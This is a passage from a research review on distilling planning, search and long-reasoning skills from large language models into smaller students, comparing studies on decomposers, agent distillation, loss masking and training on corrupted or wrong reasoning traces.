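Wu and colleagues also hoped that one decomposer could serve many solvers. Theirs worked with both GPT-4 and weaker models, although GPT-4 did nearly as well with sub-questions from a Vicuna model that had not been trained to decompose problems (88.5%, against 91.5% with the trained decomposer, on part of GSM8K).

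Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, give a reason for doubt. Their models have to find a program that turns a few example inputs into the matching outputs. Suppose the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One solution is to subtract 2 from every number, keep the positive results and double them, so a good first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer that has learned to imitate reference subgoals might propose [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which is right in three of five places but useless, because no rule that treats each number separately can turn one of the input's 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

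Zenkner and colleagues compared such an imitator with a decomposer that was also rewarded when its subgoals made their particular solver more likely to take the correct step. On one set of list problems, the imitator matched the reference subgoal 79.2% of the time and the rewarded decomposer only 31.7%. Yet the rewarded decomposer's subgoals led to more solved problems, 73.6% against 66.5%. It also did better on programs longer than any in training, 40.7% against 33.3%, but had no advantage on text problems where the order of the steps was fixed.

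The solver scored 94.7% when it was given the reference subgoals, so the reference plans themselves aren't bad. But a student that imitates a teacher's plans imperfectly can make mistakes that look small and still leave the solver stuck. Ordinary distillation gives the student no signal about which mistakes those are.

Simpler steps may transfer better. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a search for ways to break classification tasks into simple checks that a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, can carry out. The resulting breakdowns also worked on five other models without further adjustment. They raised accuracy by an average of about 11 percentage points on three of the tasks and 33 on the fourth. No student model learned from the breakdowns in this test, so it shows only that a finished plan can work on other models.

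A closer successor to Wu and colleagues' comparison comes from programming. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) used 576 software repairs by a larger model working in Claude Code, a program that lets a language model read and edit code. They trained one student on only the planning phase and another on both the planning and the repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the student model scored 42.8% before training. When the trained students worked without writing a plan first, leaving out the repairs did not lower the score. The student trained on planning alone scored 53.8%, and the one trained on both scored 52.8%. When they did write a plan first, the student that had seen repairs scored higher, 55.8% to 53.2%.

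However, the planning material contained much more than a list of sub-questions. The 576 planning phases contained 14,162 training turns, or about 25 each, and Claude Code can explore a project extensively before writing a plan. The student may therefore have learned to navigate a project with Claude Code's tools.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that planning is a general skill that transfers. They tested this only with the student trained on both phases, and only in two other coding programs, not on other subjects. The student improved by 10 points in Claude Code, but by only 3.8 and 1.6 points in the other two programs. The 1.6-point gain is eight problems out of 500, which could easily be luck.

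### What students learn from answers

Training on a strong model's answers appears to work well when people rate the results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

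The students had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When the best of them was asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave the same kind of opening overview, list of differences and closing summary as its teacher, but got the substance wrong. Raters without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss such errors. Training on more conversations did not improve the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

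Narrower training worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the students' scores on that test rose sharply. They describe this as distilling a specific behavior, which seems right. The test asked different questions, so the students had probably learned to give short factual answers using what they already knew, rather than learning most of the answers from ChatGPT.

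(Vicuna, the student in Wu and colleagues' experiment, was itself one of these imitations. The "untrained" student had therefore already learned from ChatGPT conversations, which might be why it was so good at writing sub-questions.)

Answers can also be good training material within a subject. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) compares students trained on medical questions with and without the reasoning behind the answers. The best student was trained with the reasoning, but on one dataset, MedReason, students trained on answers alone did better.

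The danger lies in answers that are new to the student. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each factual question many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, without giving it any documents to consult.

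The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fits most of the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *N*<sub>known</sub> and *N*<sub>unknown</sub> are the numbers of each kind that the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned the known half. If training continues until it has learned the rest, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

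In the worst case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. The model then correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before this training. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts.

Later researchers have tried to explain the effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts two findings. When asked an unfamiliar question, a model tends to imitate the answers it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. It also becomes more likely to output newly learned names, even where they are irrelevant.

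Apart from transfer, another argument for training on plans is that they contain few facts the student doesn't know. A large teacher's answers are bound to include such facts, and long training on them could make a small student less reliable about the facts it does know. But Gekhman and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit of plans would be small in a brief training run, because the student would barely have begun to learn the unfamiliar facts.

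### What a novice wouldn't ask

Experts ask better questions than novices, which counts against treating decomposition as a skill that needs little knowledge. The datasets in Wu and colleagues' study hardly test whether it needs more. Asked when the longest bridge in the world opened, a reader who has never heard of the bridge can still see that they must identify it and then find its opening date.

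Medicine is different. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two models with seven billion parameters each, one of which had been distilled on reasoning about mathematics and code. After the same medical training, the distilled model averaged 38.1% on five medical tests and the other averaged 52.8%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, while the other model was the general version. In one case, the distilled model reasoned soundly from correct medical facts but chose fluorometholone, a steroid eye drop, without checking whether a safer drug would do. The right answer was ketotifen, an antihistamine.

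Suppose a patient asks which drops to use for itchy, allergic eyes. A novice might plan to look up the drugs that relieve the itching, compare how well they work and recommend the strongest. That plan is logical, but it could lead to a steroid. Steroid drops can raise the pressure inside the eye and eventually damage the optic nerve, so an eye doctor would also ask about the patient's eye pressure. A novice who doesn't know about this risk has no reason to ask.

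The objection is correct but incomplete. A novice with good habits could still have asked about each drug's side effects and whether a milder one would be enough. The same questions would be just as useful for choosing a pesticide. Someone who knows no law may not think to ask whether the deadline for a lawsuit has passed, but can still ask what might make the claim fail. A student could plausibly learn such habits from plans in one subject and use them in another.

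General questions have limited use because their answers raise new questions. If a search shows that steroids can raise eye pressure, the next step is to find out whether the patient already has glaucoma. A planner that writes all its requests in advance, as Kietkajornrit and colleagues' does, can't include that question unless it already has information about the risk. A planner that writes each request after reading the previous result can get some of the missing expertise from the sources.

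## What does a student learn when it copies how a teacher searches?

A student trained on complete searches instead of plans can learn to write each request after reading the previous result. Researchers call this method agent distillation, where an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The training examples include what the teacher searched for, what came back and what the teacher did next. They therefore contain facts again, both in the retrieved pages and in the teacher's comments on them.

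### Learning from about 600 searches

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to imitate a teacher from the same family with 32 billion. Each trajectory, or record of an attempt, repeats three steps. First, the model writes what it intends to do (the thought). Then it writes a few lines of Python, which can do a calculation or call a search tool (the action). Finally, the program prints a result, such as passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia (the observation).

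The recipe is short:

1. The teacher attempts 1,000 hard HotpotQA questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, once each.
2. The researchers discard trajectories that end in a wrong answer. About 2,000 remain. The teacher got 59.3% of the HotpotQA questions right, so roughly 600 of these are searches.
3. The student trains on the trajectories twice, using LoRA.
4. In the test, the student has up to five steps to answer each question.

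For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained other students on the teacher's ordinary reasoning traces. Some of these students also received passages retrieved once for the whole question, during both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over HotpotQA, Bamboogle and two similar question sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Student size (parameters) | Reasoning traces | Traces plus passages | Search tool, no training | Search tool, trained on searches |
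|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.2 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 22.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 16.5 | 23.8 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.2 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| 7 billion | 27.9 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 |

The students that learned to search did best at every size. The largest beat the teacher working without tools, which averaged 35.8, but much of its advantage came from having a search tool. Before training, it scored 37.7 with only the search tool and instructions, and training added about four points. The smallest model gained over 20 points from training, largely because it could hardly write a working search before.

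Searching step by step also worked better than a single retrieval. On MuSiQue, where most students scored lowest, adding retrieved passages to the traces lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 9.0 to 6.6, while learning to search raised it to 19.6. But the same student did worse on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, after agent distillation (62.2) than after training on traces (72.6).

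Kang and colleagues developed the method partly for questions about rare facts, but they didn't score those questions separately. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a better indication of how much searching helps with such questions. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, once with a search engine and once without. The search engine raised accuracy from 53.9% to 63.8% on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and from 20.2% to 45.7% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works.

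### Which tokens the student trains on

The student has to read the pages that the search tool returns, but it never has to write them. Kang and colleagues therefore applied loss masking to them, as most developers of search agents do. Each token *x*<sub>t</sub> gets a mask value *m*<sub>t</sub>, which is 1 if the teacher wrote the token and 0 if it came from the question or a tool:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

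Kang and colleagues' paper includes the question "Who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived?" A distilled student answered it with the following shortened search. The mask is shown as it would apply if this were a training trajectory.

| Part | Content | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived? | No |
| Thought | Find the founder of geometry, then his city, then its founder. | Yes |
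| Action | Search for "founder of geometry" | Yes |
| Observation | Euclid, a Greek mathematician, was active in Alexandria under Ptolemy I. | No |
| Thought | The founder of geometry is Euclid. Find out where he lived. | Yes |
| Action | Search for "where did Euclid live" | Yes |
| Observation | A doubtful biography names Tyre as his birthplace. He may have come from Alexandria. | No |
| Thought | Euclid lived in Alexandria. Find out who founded it. | Yes |
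| Action | Search for "who founded Alexandria" | Yes |
| Observation | Alexander the Great founded it in 331 BC. Dinocrates was his chief architect. | No |
| Thought and answer | Alexander the Great | Yes |

The mask removes Ptolemy, Tyre and Dinocrates, but leaves Euclid, Alexandria and Alexander the Great because the teacher's thoughts and later queries repeat them. The student is therefore still trained on the facts the teacher used, and the mask mostly removes the ones the teacher ignored. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), which describes agents that search the scientific literature, gives preventing memorization as a reason for masking tool results. Masking does prevent the student from memorizing the results directly, but the student can still memorize facts that the teacher copies from them into its thoughts and queries.

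The student may still be less likely to memorize facts the teacher copies from a page than facts the teacher recalls from memory. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the student has just read the page about Euclid and gives his name a probability of 95% in the next thought. The loss on that token is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so training on it barely changes the weights. If the teacher had instead written "Euclid" before searching, and the student gave the name a probability of only 1%, the loss would be about 4.6, and training would push the student to produce the name without reading it first. Kang and colleagues didn't test what their students had memorized.

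The teacher's style did affect how much a student relied on memory. In one variant, the teacher began its first thought with the opening of an ordinary reasoning trace. This improved results on harder mathematics problems, but the students also searched less and stated more facts from memory. When asked the geometry question, one student named Euclid from memory and searched for where he had lived. It then followed a passage about Euclid, Ohio, and answered "Moses Cleaveland".

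Kang and colleagues present this as an example of the risk of hallucination, but the student recalled a correct fact and used the same query as the successful search. Its mistake was choosing a passage about a suburb of Cleveland.

### Does masking improve the student?

The clearest comparison comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Without a mask over the retrieved pages, training would also make their text more or less likely, depending on whether the model answered correctly.

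When Jin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the mask, it averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions. The same model trained without the mask averaged 34.3%. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller difference for a three-billion-parameter model, which averaged 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it. Both comparisons let the model search during the test, so they show that masking helps it answer questions, but not whether masking keeps facts out of the weights. A closed-book test of the masked and unmasked models would address that second question.

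The case for masking is weaker when a student imitates finished trajectories, since training on retrieved pages is then ordinary next-token prediction. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 records of another model typing commands into a computer terminal. One version trained only on the commands and reasoning, and the other trained on the computer's responses as well. After imitation, the two four-billion-parameter models solved 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After identical reinforcement learning, the model that had trained on the responses solved 7.2%, and the other solved 5.6%.

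With eight billion parameters, that version did slightly worse with one attempt but better with 16. Zhang and colleagues think that learning to predict a command's consequences leaves the model with more options for later training. This may not carry over to web search. A command to delete a file largely determines the result, but a search for the date Alexandria was founded doesn't contain the date, so the student would have to learn it to predict the page.

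### When the teacher hides its reasoning

Companies often show customers what their models do but not the full reasoning behind it. A student model can still learn to imitate the teacher's actions, but it has to infer that reasoning.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, turned the visible actions into hints. "Privileged information" is information that a model has during training but not afterwards. Here it took one of three forms: the teacher's tool calls in full, only the names of the tools, or a summary that the student model wrote itself. In their main method, π-Distill, one set of weights plays both roles:

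1. The model attempts a task with the hint in its instructions, and a program scores the result.
2. The "teacher" objective makes successful attempts more likely when the hint is present.
3. The "student" objective makes the same attempts more likely when it is absent.
4. A penalty keeps the predictions with and without the hint close together.

The combined objective is

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}$$

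where α sets the balance. Penaloza and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, whose reasoning is public, as the source of the actions, so they could compare the hints with imitation of the full reasoning. Their tests were travel planning and customer service for an online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Travel planning | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
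| Imitation of actions | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Imitation of actions and reasoning | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Reward only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation of actions, then reward | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Imitation of actions and reasoning, then reward | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| Actions as hints, α = 0.5 | 41.1 | 30.6 |

The hints made up for the missing reasoning, at least for this model. The advantage in the shop is small enough to be due to chance, and the travel score varied a lot between training runs. With Qwen3-4B, imitating the full reasoning and then training with reward was more competitive. That method was also the best when Penaloza and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on seven sets of questions requiring web search, a task it had not trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model did better on those questions after training with hints.

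The list of tool names is the most interesting hint for separating reasoning from facts. It gives the steps, such as looking up the customer and then the order, but leaves out which customer and which order. With only the student objective, it was consistently the best hint for the shop. It changed the model's behavior least, so attempts made with it were the easiest for a model without the hint to learn from. But this advantage depended on the method. In travel planning, full tool calls worked best for a variant in which the student makes the attempts and learns from the hinted model's probabilities.

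### Knowing when to search

Agent distillation assumes that the student will notice when it doesn't know something. *Search Wisely* (2025) distinguishes two mistakes in deciding when to search. Over-searching means looking up something the model could have worked out from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. Under-searching means completing a step without a search and getting it wrong.

Whether a model can safely skip a search depends on what it already knows. A teacher that knows Alexander founded Alexandria can skip the last search, but a student that copies the shortcut without knowing this has to guess. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. On HotpotQA, the student searched 1.89 times per question and the teacher 3.02 times, although the student presumably knew far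 less. The student scored 47.9 and the teacher 60.3.

Liu and colleagues then kept only trajectories in which the teacher looked up everything it needed, removing those with phrases such as "I remember". After training on these trajectories, the student searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6. On Bamboogle, it scored 70.6, up from 53.2 with ordinary distillation and close to the teacher's 73.1. On the much harder BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 10.0, no better than before and less than half the teacher's 21.0.

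Liu and colleagues tested whether the student could search only when it is unsure by making models answer their most confident queries from memory. When the teacher did this for 10% of its queries, its HotpotQA score fell by 0.6 points, while the student's fell by 15. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the student reliably knows. More than 40% of the teacher's queries were high-confidence by a well-calibrated measure, so the teacher had plenty it could safely answer from memory, while the student had few.

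A teacher's feedback can discourage useful searches too. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information and scores the student's own searches. Giving the teacher a relevant fact lowered the probability it assigned to 251 (63%) of 396 searches that had helped the student answer correctly. If the fact made no systematic difference, the probability would fall for about half of them.

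Their solution is to estimate the probability *k* that the student can recall the fact. Before each search, the student tries to state it 32 times, and its average confidence determines *k*. The feedback on each token is then

$$c = k\,z_{\text{use}} + (1-k)\,z_{\text{seek}}$$

Here *z*<sub>use</sub> is the feedback from a teacher that has the fact, and *z*<sub>seek</sub> is the feedback from a teacher told to look for evidence. Compared with a similar method without this adjustment, the student searched about 3% more on questions that require several facts and 7% less on simpler ones. Its average score rose only from 47.2% to 48.0%, but both changes in how often it searched were desirable.

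Always searching can make a model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Liu and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this because every question in them had an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by an average of 13 points, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined by about six points.

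More than half of that fall came from one model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so the problem is usually modest. Extra reasoning effort mostly increased token use. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o4-mini used almost three times as many tokens per correct response as at its lowest, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

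### Wording a query and reading the results

A good query depends on the model's existing guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traces where the key information in large search agents' queries first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the agents themselves rather than from anything they had retrieved. After a failed search, the agents often just reworded the query.

This causes a problem when such agents are used as teachers. A teacher that suspects the answer is Alexander the Great can search for "Alexander the Great founded Alexandria" to confirm it. Loss masking doesn't exclude the query, because the teacher wrote it, so the student is trained on the answer it contains. A student that imitates this way of searching needs equally good guesses, which a smaller model is less likely to have.

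Agents often fail to use the right page after finding it. In the same study, they used supporting evidence within three rounds of finding it less than a third of the time. The researchers also removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents then answered an average of 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any search.

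Part of that drop could reflect good judgment, because an agent that finds no support for its guess has some reason to withhold it. But *NoteVQA* (2026), a test using questions from online communities, reports that its search agent often settled on a wrong hypothesis early and then looked only for evidence that supported it. Removing trajectories with wrong answers, as Kang and colleagues did, still leaves in the training data any one-sided searches where the teacher's first guess happened to be right.

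### Copying or trial and reward?

A student trained by reinforcement learning can learn which searches it needs, given the facts it already stores. Jin and colleagues rewarded their model only for a correct final answer, and it searched more often as training went on. It averaged 43.1%, compared with 20.7% for a model trained by imitation. But the imitation model learned to answer without a search engine, so the gap doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with copying a teacher's searches.

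Penaloza and colleagues' table gives a fairer comparison. Training with reward alone beat imitating the full reasoning in the shop, 23.9% to 16.5%, and narrowly in travel planning. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Reward alone could not train a third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because it completed no tasks before training, even with hints, and so had no successes to reinforce until it had imitated some.

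This suggests that imitation teaches the format and basic actions, while reward brings most of the later improvement. *ACLArena* (2026) also finds this. On its search tasks, a model trained with reward but no prior imitation produced fewer valid outputs.

Still, imitation can teach more than a format. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) reports an agent of about 30 billion parameters trained only by imitation on 10,600 difficult trajectories. It scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, against 43.4% for Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of similar size also trained with reinforcement learning. This shows that good examples can make up for the lack of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that imitation is the better method, because the two agents trained on different data.

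Reward does not reliably teach a general skill either. After training with reward alone on the shop tasks, Penaloza and colleagues' models did worse on the seven sets of search questions than before any training. A reward for the final answer is also a crude measure of searching, as *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) points out. A lucky guess earns the full reward, while a careful search that ends in a misreading earns nothing.

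Choosing questions more carefully can make guessing less useful. *Iris* (2026) trains a pair of search agents by alternating imitation and reward, using only questions that a reference model failed without documents but answered correctly with the supporting evidence. This filter helps with both imitation and reward training, but it works best if the reference model knows at least as much as the teacher. Otherwise the teacher may still know some of the answers, and its trajectories will include shortcuts that the student can't safely copy.

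## When a student copies long reasoning traces, does it learn their structure or their content?

Search trajectories mix a teacher's method with facts from the pages it read. Mathematical traces are easier to study part by part, because researchers can change the numbers, the final answer or the order of the steps and see which change makes the student worse. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write traces thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake, write something like "Wait" and try another. Students trained on such traces often improve a great deal, even when the traces end in wrong answers. The experiments partly support some researchers' conclusion that students learn the structure of the reasoning and not its content, but the content tested is mostly arithmetic, not facts about the world.

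### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics and coding traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (5 problems to 17).

To find out what the student was learning, the researchers took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, corrupted them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. Some versions changed the content by replacing digits with random ones or removing keywords such as "wait" and "but". Another replaced the correct traces with the same number of traces that had wrong final answers.

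Li and colleagues also changed the structure of the traces. They used a language model to divide each trace into steps, with a new step at each check or change of approach. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced some of the steps, taking the replacements from other problems. They did not change the tidy solution at the end of each trace. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

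| Training traces | Average score, by share changed |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0; 100%: 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9; 100%: 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2; 100%: 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5; 100%: 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0; 100%: 44.5 |

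Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Shuffling the steps is the best evidence for this, because it keeps every word of the trace and changes only the order. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the benefit of training. More than 92% of the student's responses then opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

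The small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the keywords apparently did more harm than removing all of them, which only noise would explain. Traces with a third of their steps out of order, missing or irrelevant harmed the student about as much as traces with wrong answers. Structure looks more important than content only when the damage is heavy, but the heaviest damage to content did by far the most harm.

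The collapse from 62.0 to 2.7 has a simple likely explanation. If a share *c* of the digits gets a random replacement from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-c) + \frac{c}{10} = 1 - 0.9c$$

and each wrong digit with probability *c*/10. At 70%, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each of the others only 7%. A student that can work out the right digit from the context therefore still sees it more often than any other, and learns to prefer it. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, and the student learns to write numbers at random. So the student can tolerate a lot of noise in the content, as long as the correct content still stands out.

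Inserting irrelevant steps is not a purely structural change either, since it might put combinatorics in the middle of a geometry problem. Deleting steps makes the traces shorter as well as less coherent. Still, the deletion results show that a student can pick up the style of long reasoning without the benefit. Trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower.

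### Training on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, examined wrong answers more thoroughly. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, attempted 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They trained students on either the correct or the wrong traces and averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

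| Student | Untrained | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The table covers the ordinary loss, −log *p*. When results from a second loss are included, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the improvement. The share of the improvement is the fairer measure because it leaves out what the students could do before training. In the table, Llama kept less of the improvement, about 79%.

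This is a striking result, but a trace with a wrong answer can be mostly right. Yu and colleagues give the example of this product:

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Each factor has the form (*k* + 1)/*k*, so almost everything cancels, leaving 502. The wrong trace includes the correct simplification and the cancellation, but starts *k* at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A student that copies it sees a good method, several true statements and one mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct, so the experiment shows that students tolerate local mistakes, not that they can learn from bad reasoning.

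Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems used for training. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training, 34.6% after training on wrong traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones. They reason that a student that memorized facts from the wrong traces would have learned the wrong answers and done worse.

That evidence would be more convincing if the teacher had made the same mistake every time. Over 16 attempts, it could go wrong in several ways, which gives the student no single false answer to memorize. But a teacher that had learned the wrong length for the Rhine would write 1,320 km in every trace about the river. Training on random digits or scattered mistakes can't show whether a student would pick up a consistent falsehood like that.

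Wrong traces can help when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, Yu and colleagues raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score from 20.4% to 26.4% by adding five times as many wrong ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### Problems the student could already solve

Training students on 16,000 problems instead of 500 made practically no difference to their average scores in an experiment by Yu and colleagues. The wider range of problems should have helped if the students learned mainly from the problems' content. The experiment compared 500 problems attempted 128 times each with 16,000 attempted four times each, and kept only the correct traces. The averages for 500 and 16,000 problems, respectively, were 28.0% and 26.8% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 43.8% in both cases for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.9% and 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 29.1% and 28.8% for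 Llama.

Yu and colleagues then trained students only on problems the students could already solve, meaning those the students got right in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected enough traces to match the amount of training on 3,000 random problems. They report that the scores closely matched those from the random problems, which averaged 47.5% for the 14-billion-parameter student.

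The answers to these easy problems can't have been new to the students. The traces might still have contained an unfamiliar method or theorem, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test reduces the role of new knowledge without ruling it out. But a few hundred easy problems seem unlikely to supply enough new mathematics to explain such a large gain.

Much of the gain seems to come from the student more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its average success rate per attempt was only 19.1%. Training on correct traces raised the average to 42.8%, but the share solved at least once rose only to 69.6%. Li and colleagues similarly found that their students gained about as much from training as they would have from taking the best of 2 to 16 attempts before training.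 Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely solved OlympiadBench problems in eight attempts, barely improved.

At least part of the gain must come from learning to finish and to answer in the expected form, rather than from better reasoning. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, offers four options per question, so guessing gets about 25%. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% before training on mathematics traces and 29.6% after. The first score is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer before training.

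The skill also carries over between subjects. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model on correct traces for science questions, it averaged 44.6% on mathematics, slightly more than after training on mathematics traces. When they trained it on incorrect science traces, it averaged 43.7%. General habits such as working in steps and reaching a conclusion would explain this better than scientific facts would.

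### A teacher from the same family

Yu and colleagues' main teacher, Qwen3-4B, is a further-trained version of their student, Qwen3-4B-Base. Because the two share the same pre-training, the teacher probably knew few facts that the student didn't. The student's 24-point gain is therefore good evidence that reasoning can improve without many new facts. For the same reason, the pair is a poor test of whether a student would also learn facts from a teacher that knew much more.

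The researchers repeated the test with a teacher from another company, Google's Gemma3-12B-it. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.5% after training on Gemma's correct traces and 38.4% after training on its wrong ones, compared with 42.8% and 43.2% when the teacher was a related model. Correctness again made little difference, but the student gained less, even though Gemma was the larger teacher.

A shared origin might help because a student learns more easily from a related model's reasoning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports a related result for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each token. The method worked only if the two models had compatible ways of thinking and the teacher had abilities the student lacked. Gemma could also be a worse mathematics teacher, and Yu and colleagues' comparison can't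 separate the two explanations.

### Mathematics contains few facts to learn

A student model that has learned the rules can work out most of the digits that Li and colleagues scrambled, so those digits aren't factual content. It can therefore assign a low probability to a wrong number, which it couldn't do for a wrong founding date of an obscure town. Students might tolerate errors less well in history or medicine, where a wrong fact can look as plausible as the right one.

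The students' pre-training matters for the same reason. All of these students had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and could solve some of the problems. A student whose pre-training included no algebra would presumably struggle to learn the rules from traces full of mistakes. Synthetic tests, in which researchers control every fact a model is given, can separate skill from facts more cleanly.

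Li and colleagues do offer indirect evidence about whether the student gained knowledge. LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, although earlier research had found it worse at adding knowledge. They infer that the student learned patterns of reasoning and acquired little knowledge. That is plausible, but the result could be the same if the student had also learned a modest number of facts that didn't affect its mathematics score.

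They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The student scored 74.1 before training, 78.4 after full fine-tuning on 17,000 traces from QwQ, and 73.0 when the 17,000 traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Longer reasoning could raise the score without the student learning any new facts, and forgetting a few facts could lower it. A closed-book test of simple factual questions, given before and after training, would better measure which facts the student gained or lost.

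### Does the trace or the answer do the teaching?

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) used loss masking to train students on different parts of each example: the question, the trace, the final answer section or a combination of these. The students were Qwen3 base models, tested on AIME 2024 and 2025.

Training on the answer section alone gave the lowest scores, and adding the question helped only a little. Every combination that included the trace scored much higher, and including the question or answer as well made little difference.

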